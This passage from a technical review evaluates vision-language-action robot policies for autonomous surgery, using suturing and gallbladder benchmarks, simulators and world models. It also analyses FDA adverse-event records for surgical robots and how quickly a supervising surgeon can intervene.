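| GR00T-H | 5 of 20 | 73% | 54% |
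| GR00T-N1.6 | 0 of 20 | 37% | 30% |
| ACT | 0 of 20 | 50% | 5% |

ACT scored only 15% on picking up and passing the needle and failed everything else. GR00T-N1.6's scores fell only slightly, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from broad training on ordinary robot data. Surgical training helped most with the throw and extraction, where GR00T-H scored 42.5% and GR00T-N1.6 scored 5%. On knot tying they were nearly equal, at 50% and 45%.

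The paper's text gives 10 trials per task, but a caption gives 20. Twenty is more likely, because ACT's 15% and the 45% for knot tying would be 3 and 9 successes out of 20 but are not whole numbers out of 10. GR00T-H's 42.5% fits neither count unless the team gave half credit or scored the throw and the extraction separately, which would allow 17 out of 40. Even with 20 trials, a gap of five points is one success, which is too small to show a real difference.

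A new wound under a different lamp is a mild change compared with a new patient. GR00T-H still lost about 19 percentage points.

### Twenty-nine steps on pork belly

For a more realistic test, the team used pork belly with the skin on and divided one suture into 29 subtasks, including opening the wound and cutting the thread. GR00T-H tried each subtask ten times and succeeded in 64% of the 290 attempts.

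GR00T-H's success rate varied widely between steps. It picked up the needle in 10 of 10 attempts, passed it between grippers in 9 or 10, and completed all three knot-tying steps every time. It opened the wound in only 4 of 10 attempts. The sequence requires grabbing the tail of the thread three times, and the model succeeded in 5, 6 and 3 of 10 attempts. It succeeded in 2 and 3 of 10 attempts at the two thread-cutting steps.

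Each step was tested separately, with its own written instruction. Nelson and colleagues did not report a complete suture on pork belly, and one would be very unlikely at these success rates, because both cuts would succeed about 6% of the time even if every earlier step went perfectly.

### Why 99% per step is not enough

If the 29 steps are independent and the robot gets only one attempt at each, a 99% success rate per step gives a product of 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.75 for the whole suture. A robot that fails only one step in a hundred would therefore fail one suture in four. To finish 95% of sutures, it would need

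*p* = 0.95^(1/29) ≈ 0.998

at each step, or about one failure in 570 attempts. If every step had GR00T-H's average of 64%, the robot would finish about one suture in 400,000. Unequal rates with the same average make the product smaller still, so this is the best case.

Ten trials per step are too few to show that a robot is near the required level. A robot that succeeds in all ten could still have a true success rate of 69%. To show with 95% confidence that a step succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, a team would need about 1,500 consecutive successes.

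Steps in a real suture are not independent. A throw can count as a success and still leave the needle at an angle that makes it hard to pull out, so multiplying the steps' success rates may overestimate how often the whole suture succeeds. GR00T-H's result on the familiar SutureBot test suggests this. If the three tasks were independent, an average success rate of 73% would let at most 39% of runs finish. GR00T-H finished 25%, although with so few trials the difference could be chance.

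The product can also underestimate the chance of success, because a robot can try again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can retry a failed step once. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing all 29 steps rises from 23% to 93%. This is a good argument for SRT-H's corrective instructions, but a second attempt helps only if the policy detects the failure and the failure did no lasting damage.

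### Where these policies fail

The failures fall roughly into four groups: fine contact, cutting, accumulated error and unfamiliar conditions. A failed run can belong to more than one group.

Fine-contact steps require the instrument to touch something thin or soft at exactly the right point. On pork belly, GR00T-H struggled to readjust the needle, spread the wound and catch the thread, none of which involves a complicated plan. Nelson and colleagues think that more demonstrations of the weak steps, along with labels for moments of contact, could fix much of this.

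There is some evidence that more data alone won't be enough. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four policies to do an assistant's job during suturing by grabbing the loose thread and pulling it tight. They used a low-cost robot arm, two webcams and a silicone pad. With all 160 demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of trials. The most common mistake, stopping short of the thread or reaching past it, happened in 20% to 35% of all trials. Extra demonstrations nearly eliminated aimless movements but did little to reduce these depth errors. Wang and colleagues suspect that the images don't contain enough information about the distance to a thin thread. If so, surgical policies may need better depth sensing as well as more recordings. Only 44% of the datasets in Open-H include stereo endoscope video, which lets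 surgeons see depth.

GR00T-H's most consistent weakness on pork belly was cutting thread. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the quick, precise movement may be the problem. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Open-H, tested a riskier cut. After a person had placed three clips on a gallbladder's cystic duct or artery, the robot had to cut through the clipped duct or artery with scissors without damaging other tissue. A person stopped any trial that looked likely to cause damage, and the team counted it as a failure.

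They fine-tuned three policies on 700 demonstrations with a model gallbladder, then repeated the training with 700 clips of surgical video added. The video had no usable record of the robot's movements, so software estimated them from the pictures. Each policy had 20 attempts in each setting:

| Policy and training | Model gallbladder | Normal pig gallbladder | Unusual pig gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|
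| GR00T-H, model only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H, with video | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| ACT, model only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT, with video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π₀, model only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π₀, with video | 13 | 7 | 4 |

In the unusual gallbladders, the positions of the duct and artery were swapped, or the two were still partly covered by tissue. π₀ is a general-purpose VLA with no surgical training of its own.

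The fall from 16 successes to 4 is a reason for caution about bench results. GR00T-H's earlier training included about 17 hours of recordings from pig gallbladders, but that training did not carry over after the team fine-tuned GR00T-H on a bench model. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained only on the bench model tended to misjudge depth or reach for the wrong tube, and did so less often after training with video.

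The results also give some reason to doubt that surgery needs foundation models. Once ACT had the video, it did at least as well as GR00T-H, although the difference between 14 and 11 could easily be due to chance. Broad training seems to matter most when the demonstrations lack variety. In a separate test, policies trained only on a silicone pad had to pick up a needle from pig liver and gallbladder. GR00T-H succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and ACT in 1. With video added, each succeeded in 10.

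Doubling the silicone-pad demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 did not help, and GR00T-H's successes on pig tissue fell from 8 to 5. Training on the tissue videos with estimated movements raised the average success rate on tissue across the three policies by 16.7 percentage points, but the gain was only 2.5 points when the team used the same videos with the movements set to zero. The estimates were rough, with an average position error of 6.3 mm for the needle holder and 9.5 mm for the scissors. They may still have been useful because the policy learns from the change between frames, so a constant position error matters less.

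A policy can be competent at each step and still rarely finish because errors accumulate. Unfamiliar conditions include a new wound, worn instruments and swapped anatomy. A hospital can standardise its lamps and replace instruments on schedule, but its patients will still differ.

These four groups cover only the failures that a bench test can reveal. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H cannot detect tearing tissue, a failing instrument or a moving patient, but its scores do not reflect this. A separate monitor like the one Huang and colleagues built might detect some of these events. GR00T-H's developers call for animal tests before anyone considers using any part of the system on people.

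### Testing in a simulator

Physical tests are slow, and the pork belly experiment alone took 290 attempts. A simulator can run many more without using up tissue, and it can give every policy exactly the same scene.

Sun, He and colleagues published *SurgVLA-Bench* in June 2026 as the first benchmark designed specifically for surgical VLAs. They tested four general-purpose VLAs on eight surgical tasks, with 50 trials per task, after fine-tuning each model on about 800 simulated demonstrations divided by level of difficulty. They did not test GR00T-H.

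| Task | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch tissue to cauterise it | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze, with other objects present | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up needle, with other objects present | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the right part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
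| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA was good at finding the right place on an organ but often failed to close the gripper. π₀ and π₀.₅ could pick up gauze but hardly ever cauterised or clipped the right spot. None picked up a needle more than 10% of the time, because they didn't learn how to turn the gripper to match the needle's thin, curved shape.

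Training on several tasks together seems to have caused part of the problem. SmolVLA, the smallest model, never picked up the gauze when it was trained on that task along with others, but succeeded 82% of the time when it was trained on that task alone. This is discouraging for efforts to build one model that can perform a whole operation.

Sun and colleagues also changed the wording of the instructions, for example from "pick up" to "lift" and from "touch" to "contact". OpenVLA's results changed little, though it got better at grasping gauze, while π₀.₅ became clearly worse at picking up gauze. More detailed instructions, such as to pick up the gauze and not the needle, also made π₀.₅ worse, especially when the team used them during training. A surgeon would expect extra detail to make a command safer. These were ordinary changes of wording, and someone who tampered with the camera images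 or instructions might cause much worse errors.

The way the simulator handles grasping limits what can be concluded from the scores. Its physics engine handles rigid objects but copes poorly with soft ones, so Sun and colleagues replaced the physics of contact with a rule that attaches an object to the gripper when the gripper is in the right place and moving in the right way. They based these conditions on observations of real robots, so the rule may be a reasonable guide to whether a grasp would work. But an attached object can't slip, and the rule doesn't calculate how hard the gripper squeezes. A policy that would crush a vessel could therefore get the same score as one that holds it gently.

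A low score is much stronger evidence about how a policy would perform in surgery than a high one. A policy that can't find the needle in a clean simulated scene is unlikely to find it in a bleeding patient, but the score doesn't measure how a policy handles force, tearing or bleeding.

The low needle scores also depend on the models and the training data. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 demonstrations on SurRoL, the platform on which SurgVLA-Bench is built. Their model, which predicts video and movements together, picked up the needle in 99% of 100 trials. π₀.₅ succeeded in 8%, even with that much data. An older imitation-learning method reached 95%, so the task was not hard for every kind of policy.

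The study by Bao and colleagues also shows how reporting only the best version of a model makes a method look more dependable than it is. They first trained their model on surgical video with no record of movements, then on the demonstrations. In one test, it succeeded 86% of the time after 80,000 training steps but only 34% after 120,000. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples.

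### Simulating the camera instead of the tissue

Nelson and colleagues built another kind of simulator from Open-H, a world model called Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator. It takes one camera image and the next 12 planned movements, and generates the 12 images that should follow. It then generates another 12 starting from the last of these, and so on. The model learned from recordings of nine robot platforms, so nobody had to program the mechanics of tissue.

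To check it, the team took recordings it had not trained on, gave it the first image and the recorded movements, and compared the generated video with the real one over 72 images, or about seven seconds. One of their measures was the average difference in brightness between matching pixels:

*L*₁ = (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the real and generated values of pixel *i*, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the number of pixels. The other measure compared local structure, such as edges and contrast. The generated video stayed close to the real one on the bench and was less accurate on tissue, where reflections, moving lights and soft anatomy make prediction harder.

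A surgeon can't use either measure to judge whether the patient would be safe. Each image has 512 × 288 = 147,456 pixels. Suppose a clip fills a patch of 20 × 20 pixels and the model draws it on the wrong tube. Even if every pixel in that patch is as wrong as it can be, the average error rises by only 400/147,456, or about 0.003. If the model instead draws the scene correctly but 1% too bright, the error rises by 0.01. The harmless change in brightness therefore adds more than three times as much error as the misplaced clip. Some harm, such as a weakened duct that leaks two days later, doesn't appear on camera.

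Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether the instruments are in the right place or whether the tissue behaves plausibly. They tried comparing instrument positions in the real and generated video, but this did not work reliably across robots. The comparison also requires a real recording of the same movements, which doesn't exist when a new policy controls the simulated robot.

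Because Open-H contains few failures, a world model trained on it may show a successful grasp when the real needle would have slipped. This would make a bad policy look good, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test.

World models can still save time. While developing GR00T-H, the team used an earlier world model to generate videos of each candidate policy suturing, and a second model judged which steps had succeeded. The scores correlated strongly with results on the real robot, so they helped the team decide which versions to test physically. Correlation is enough to choose between candidates, but a regulator would need to know the actual failure rate, and a simulator that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points would still correlate perfectly with reality.

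### Newer surgical models

Later work has started to address these weaknesses in world models. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a successor that runs in real time, so a person in a virtual-reality headset or a learned policy can control the simulated instruments as the video plays. The paper argues that research on surgical world models has largely measured appearance, and it outlines other tests. *Surgical Video Generation From Diffusion to World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models that generate surgical video to match a description from those that predict how a scene changes in response to an action, and only the second kind could test a policy.

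*SurgGenesis* (2026) predicts video from a written description of the phase of the operation and the action under way. It assesses realism separately from whether the video follows the description, because a realistic clip can still omit the requested action. A second model checks whether that action appears in the video. This check detects a simulated grasper that does nothing when it should pull, but is less suited to judging whether the grasper pulled too hard. *SAW* (2026) controls the generated video with the path of the instrument tip, which is closer to what a robot policy outputs, and adds a training penalty for implausible depth.

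NVIDIA has released a version of GR00T-H based on its newer N1.7 robot model. The liposuction dataset *HumynexSurg-1* (2026) lists this version among its references. *MedVLA* (2026) proposes a VLA that is hierarchical, like SRT-H, for precise work by medical robots.

Other researchers have given a model control of only the camera. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) trains one policy to carry out six kinds of camera movement on a surgeon's instruction, and the policy could perform them in a preliminary evaluation. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) adapts π₀.₅, the model that performed poorly with needles in simulation, to steer a flexible endoscope towards a target that is not yet in view. It gives the model earlier images as well as the current one, because a single image can't show which areas the endoscope has already viewed. The model only has to bend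 the tip in two dimensions, which is much simpler than suturing with two instruments.

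## Injuries and malfunctions reported with devices already in use

The experimental policies failed on silicone, on dead tissue and in simulators, but devices already in hospitals have a record of injuries. That record shows how harm comes to light once a machine is in everyday use. The most useful examples are teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci, the TruDi navigation system for sinus surgery, and ROBODOC, a robot that milled bone for hip implants. None of them uses a VLA model, but a VLA robot would share much of their hardware, and its accidents in the United States would go into the same database as theirs.

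### The FDA's adverse event database

Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain suspected problems with medical devices to the FDA, and clinicians and patients may also report them. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. A report contains the names of the device and its maker, the dates, a category (malfunction, injury, death or other) and a free-text description, often with comments from the manufacturer.

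In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million of these records for events involving robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. They wrote software to extract details from the free text and checked its output by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, which works out to roughly one report for every 164 operations.

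The 144 deaths include many that reporters attributed to causes other than the robot. The team read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012, in which reporters attributed 43 deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's health and 6 to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave no usable explanation.

The malfunctions fall into these groups, some of which overlap:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switched to surgery without the robot |
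|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| Other, such as broken cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

Arcing, in which current jumps from the instrument to nearby tissue, injured patients most often. System errors and video problems caused few injuries but accounted for most of the operations that surgeons had to finish without the robot.

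"Unintended operation" covers arms that moved without a command and instruments that the robot failed to recognise. The study's preprint, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), includes some of the worst cases. In one, a robot arm jumped and its forceps cut an artery in the patient's chest. In another, during a heart bypass, an instrument seemed to stick, then sprang forward and punctured an artery when the surgeon moved the hand control.

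Many accidents had several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that restarting could not clear. The surgeon chose to work the endoscope by hand instead of converting to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training in handling such errors. However, the database records the whole event under only one category.

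### Who files the reports

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports in the database, which probably affects what it contains. Of the 410 injury reports up to 2012, 62% involved a device malfunction and only 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. By contrast, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 American malpractice cases and concluded that most claims concerned human error. One of the exceptions was a $700,000 settlement over a liver cut during a gallbladder removal, which the patient's side blamed on a spontaneous movement of the robot's arm.

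Both impressions could come from the same operations, since companies report faulty devices and patients sue surgeons. Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that events caused by human error are less likely to be reported to the FDA.

A surgeon who clips the wrong duct today has made a surgical error, and perhaps nobody will report it as a problem with the robot. The same mistake by a VLA would be a device error, so reports of device problems could rise after hospitals adopt autonomous robots even if patients suffer no more injuries than before.

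### When reports rise faster than use

MAUDE does not record how many operations a device was used in, so researchers have to get that number elsewhere. For the years before 2010, Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated the number of robotic procedures by measuring graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations.

Suppose hospitals use a robot in 10,000 operations one year and the FDA receives 20 reports about it. A few years later, there are 80,000 operations and 200 reports. Reports have risen tenfold, but the rate per operation has risen by only a quarter, from 0.20% to 0.25%. With only 20 reports in the first year, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so even that increase could be due to chance.

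The number of reports also depends on how many events people bother to report:

reports = operations × true event rate × share of events reported

The 220 reports are consistent with either a steady rate of events or a rising one, depending on what share of events people reported. If that share was 20% in the first year and 25% in the later one, the true rate was 1% in both years and the robot was as safe as before. If the share fell from 20% to 10%, the true rate rose from 1% to 2.5%.

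Between 2006 and 2013, the number of reports per year about surgical robots rose about 32-fold while the number of procedures rose tenfold, but injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the extra reports came from a 2012 change in how the manufacturer reported broken cables and from publicity about robot safety in early 2013.

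People also seem to report only a small share of events. Hospitals that studied their own robots found malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, about six times the rate in the FDA data.

Rates also vary by type of operation. There were 52 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in a group made up mostly of heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues think harder operations and less experience with the robot may explain such differences.

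### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi guides surgeons by showing them where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but it doesn't move anything itself. This guidance is useful in sinus surgery because the sinuses lie close to the brain and to the carotid arteries that supply it. Its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

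Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, compared the FDA reports from before and after the change. There were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before it, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

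Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. The other claims that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were ongoing when it published.

Acclarent denies the allegations and argues in court that it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Integra sees no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

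Integra is right about what a report can establish, but this doesn't show that the software was safe. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, from eight in about three years to 100 in about four years. The article gives no count of TruDi operations in either period. If surgeons used the device nine times as often in the second period, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. More thorough reporting could also explain the increase, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about a single incident.

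It is also unclear which part of TruDi would have been at fault. Most of the alleged errors concern the instrument's position, which TruDi was already tracking before 2021. Acclarent described AI functions that label anatomy and draw a route. A tracking fault could produce a wrong position without any AI involvement, although the update may also have changed the tracking software. The two stroke cases do little to distinguish these explanations, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

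MAUDE has no field that reliably identifies an AI error, so anyone looking for such errors has to search the free text. Reuters matched the reports against the FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices, which the agency says is incomplete, and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of these mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That count may include guesses about the cause, and it may miss software faults that people described only by their effects, such as a wrong position on a screen.

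Often only the manufacturer has the data needed to determine whether a device malfunctioned. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on the way data were displayed, and declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders don't have the data to check its conclusion.

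Other databases may not add independent evidence. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on one of the TruDi stroke cases, *Incident 1436*, relies on the Reuters report and records the AI's role as an allegation.

A better test would compare injury rates under the old and new software in similar operations. For a single accident, investigators could run the recorded scan and tracking data through both versions to see whether only the new one showed the wrong position.

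### ROBODOC and harm without a malfunction

A robot can also harm patients while working as designed, and incident reports are poorly suited to detecting such harm. ROBODOC, developed from an industrial robot, milled a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a plan made before the operation. The more precise fit was meant to help bone grow into the implant. German hospitals used ROBODOC in about 10,000 operations between 1994 and 2004, according to the German computing association FIfF (2008).

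In one small study on cadaver bones, ROBODOC reproduced the planned implant angle more accurately than surgeons did by hand. But when Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or manual surgery, the system failed in 18% of the robotic operations and the surgeon had to finish by hand.

The review *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that the new hip dislocated in 11 patients (18%) in the trial's robotic group and 3 (4%) in the manual group. Surgeons had to operate again to revise the implant in 15% of the robotic group and 3% of the manual group. The percentages imply a robotic group of 61, so they seem to leave out the 13 patients whose operations surgeons finished by hand. Even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the robotic group's dislocation rate would still be 15%.

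Precise milling of the bone doesn't prevent every cause of dislocation. Dislocation is also a known complication of ordinary hip surgery, so a surgeon who sees one has little reason to suspect the robot. A higher rate becomes visible only when someone compares similar patients operated on with and without the robot. A VLA that placed every clip slightly too close to the bile duct might similarly cause harm by raising the rate of familiar complications.

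Patients also went to court. KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (2005) quotes a news report that a group in Germany had sued ROBODOC's maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, calling the robot "defective and dangerous". Another patient, whose operation left her with nerve damage affecting her leg and foot, took her case against the doctor to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. In *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the court ruled that the doctor was not liable. According to ZWP online, this was because she already knew that conventional hip surgery could damage the nerve. But the court also required doctors who use a new method that is not yet established to warn patients that it may have unknown risks.

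ROBODOC's results are weak evidence about the safety of newer hip robots. The review *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of the robotic group returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of the manual group. However, the groups may still have differed in ways the matching didn't account for. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of voting delegates agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations.

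### What a VLA robot would inherit

An error in location would probably be more dangerous with a VLA than with TruDi. A surgeon who distrusts a navigation display can stop and compare it with the endoscope view. A VLA acts on its own estimate of where things are, and a supervising surgeon would have to notice the error from the instrument's movement.

A robot controlled by a VLA would have almost the same hardware faults as current systems, since its arms, cables and instruments would be much the same. These faults remain common in newer machines. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analysed 521 FDA reports from 2017 to 2021 and found that hardware failure during surgery was the most frequent problem. The VLA would also have to recognise such faults. If an instrument tip breaks off, a surgeon stops and looks for the missing piece, but a policy trained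 on intact instruments might carry on.

Interrupted operations would be harder to manage with autonomous robots. Most handover plans assume that the surgeon can take over at the console, but an error that disables the robot's arms also disables teleoperation. In the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, the team switched to another technique after 62% of system errors. Hospitals would therefore still need someone in the room who can finish the operation by hand, even if the robot stops partway through a step.

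VLA robots would introduce failures in which every component works. The da Vinci measures a joint's angle with two sensors, and the most frequent error codes in Alemzadeh and colleagues' preprint mean that the two readings did not match. The same check would protect a patient from a faulty joint on a VLA robot. It would not detect a policy that sends a working arm to the wrong duct, because both sensors would show that the arm went where the policy sent it.

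A policy could also misinterpret an instruction or assign high confidence to an incorrect output. An update could introduce the same error in every hospital on the same day, whereas a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. A new camera could make the policy perform worse even if no part is defective, and investigators would find this hard to classify as a malfunction.

### What a recording would need to contain

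Alemzadeh and colleagues call for better ways to log and report incidents. For an autonomous error, a paragraph of free text written days later would rarely be enough. Investigators would need a recording made during the operation, with every entry timed by the same clock:

- Video: the images that the model actually received from each camera. A frozen or delayed picture might not show up in a separate recording made for the surgeon.
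- Instruction: the surgeon's words, the text that the software passed to the model and, in a system like SRT-H, each instruction from the high-level policy.
- Model version: the exact model, its settings and the layer fitted to that robot. Some policies generate movements from random noise, so the recording should include the noise as well.
- Confidence: the score at each moment, the threshold for stopping, and any alarm.
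- Commands: the movements the model planned, those the robot carried out, the measured positions of the joints, error codes, and when the electric current was on.
- Interventions: who controlled the instruments at each moment, and every stop, correction or override by the surgeon or the bedside team.

Without a recording, several different accidents could all produce the same report, that a robot clipped the wrong duct. If the arm's measured position differed from the commanded one, the arm or its sensors are the likely cause. If the arm followed the command and the image was clear, the policy is suspect. The instruction might also have been wrong, or an alarm might have sounded two seconds before the clip closed, too late for the surgeon to react.

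Investigators could also run the same version of the model on the stored images and instruction to see whether it repeats the movement, then try the previous version. Comparing the results would help show whether an update introduced the error, though not why the model made it. Some causes, such as a weak spot in the tissue that no camera could see, would still be missing from the recording.

People outside the company would need access to these recordings. In the TruDi case, a court order prevented Reuters from reviewing the surgeon's records. Hospitals would also have to keep recordings of operations that went well. If they kept only those that ended in injury, investigators might find that the camera had frozen just before an artery was cut, but they couldn't tell how often it froze in operations where no one was hurt.

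## What a supervising surgeon can catch

Most proposals for autonomous surgery rely on a surgeon to notice the robot's mistakes in time to prevent an injury. How well the surgeon can do this depends largely on where they are looking when the robot makes a mistake and how fast the instrument is moving.

### Approving, watching and being on call

A surgeon could approve each step before the robot carries it out, watch continuously with a stop control, or do other work until the robot signals for help. Clipping the cystic duct shows how much these arrangements differ.

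If the surgeon must approve each step, the robot brings up the clip applier, shows the planned clip position and waits. The surgeon has to see both edges of the duct, be sure it is the cystic duct, and accept or reject the position. Nothing moves in the meantime, so there is no time pressure. But the surgeon approves only the plan, and the clip can still land in the wrong place if the tissue slips afterwards.

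A surgeon who watches continuously has to spot a wrong movement and press stop within a second or two. Surgeons who operate with their own hands know where the instrument is going next, but a surgeon watching a learned policy has to work this out from the movement, unless the system displays its next step, as SRT-H does.

Before a surgeon on call can fix a problem, they have to find out which step the robot had reached, which tissue it is holding, and whether anything is bleeding. A delay of minutes is acceptable if the robot is holding still beside an intact duct, but not if an artery is bleeding. On-call supervision also catches only the problems that the robot detects. A policy that is confidently wrong will not call anyone, whatever rule it uses to decide when to ask.

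*Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) compared levels of supervision in two surgical experiments. For simple tasks, such as a horizontal incision, the robot did best with minimal supervision. Closer human involvement improved performance on more complex tasks but made them take longer.

### Six millimetres

Suppose the robot moves an instrument in the wrong direction at 5 mm per second. The surgeon takes 1 second to notice and press stop, and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to halt. The instrument travels

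5 mm/s × (1 s + 0.2 s) = 6 mm

The main bile duct of a healthy adult is usually no more than about 6 mm wide, and the cystic duct and cystic artery are often 2 or 3 mm. An instrument that starts next to one of them could therefore cross its whole width before stopping.

Slowing the robot down is the simplest way to give the surgeon more time to react. With the same reaction time, a limit of about 1.7 mm per second would keep the overshoot to 2 mm. The last centimetre of an approach would then take 6 seconds instead of 2, which adds little to the operation if the limit applies only near important structures. Some of the benefit may disappear, though, because a slow drift in the wrong direction is harder to notice.

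A forbidden zone, which the software blocks the instrument from entering, doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. It works well for bone, but soft tissue moves, so the software has to track the duct it is protecting. If it mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it will protect the wrong one. The zone also can't be very wide, because the robot works right next to structures it must not damage.

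Speed limits don't help much with a clip because the jaws can close in a fraction of a second, so the robot has to pause before closing them. A five-second pause before each of the six clips and two cuts in SRT-H's procedure would add only 40 seconds. After the pause, the robot could either wait for the surgeon's approval or go ahead unless the surgeon objects. With the second option, it would go ahead even if the surgeon had looked away.

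None of these measures would reliably stop a robot that pulls too hard on tissue, since the instrument may be in the right place and hardly moving.

### How quickly people take over

The one-second reaction time assumes that the surgeon is already watching. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) tested people who weren't already watching, using a da Vinci console connected to a driving simulator instead of a surgical robot.

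Fifteen volunteers with driving licences kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and the self-driving switched off, 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. Each volunteer did four runs, two in which the pedestrian stepped into the road and two in which the alarm was false.

Drivers took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the others. These times run until the driver first moved the controls, so most of the three seconds had passed before drivers began to steer or brake. Repeating the task did not make them faster.

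Understanding the situation may matter more than speed. Drivers averaged 3.9 points on a questionnaire about their surroundings after runs without a collision and 2.8 after runs with one. This evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078) and the analysis appears to treat 60 runs by 15 people as independent. Levendovics and colleagues found a stronger link in the last two runs, but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four runs separately. After the two false alarms, 27% and 40% of the drivers failed to identify the automation as the cause. A surgeon who takes over without knowing why the robot stopped could easily correct the wrong thing.

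Better interfaces can shorten takeovers by several seconds. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), an interface that communicates with the driver through touch cut the average takeover time from about 8 seconds to 4.4. The two studies may have measured takeover differently, so their times are not directly comparable.

These delays add to the time a monitor needs to detect a failure. Huang's world-model monitor, which compares the camera image with a prediction, sounded its alarm 0.98 seconds after a failure began, on average. If the instrument keeps moving at 5 mm per second, the distances are:

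| What happens after the alarm | Total delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops itself | 1.2 s | 6 mm |
| A watching surgeon reacts in 1 second | 2.2 s | 11 mm |
| A surgeon busy with something else reacts in 2.7 seconds | 3.9 s | 19 mm |

The robot should therefore usually stop before it calls the surgeon. But stopping isn't always safe, because a robot that freezes while pulling on tissue keeps the tissue under tension, and a bleeding vessel continues to bleed.

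A surgeon who has looked away would probably need more than 2.7 seconds to take over. A driver can often just brake, but a surgeon may have to release tissue, find the source of bleeding and choose another instrument. On the other hand, the volunteers had only a minute's practice in the simulator, while a surgeon would know the anatomy and the console well.

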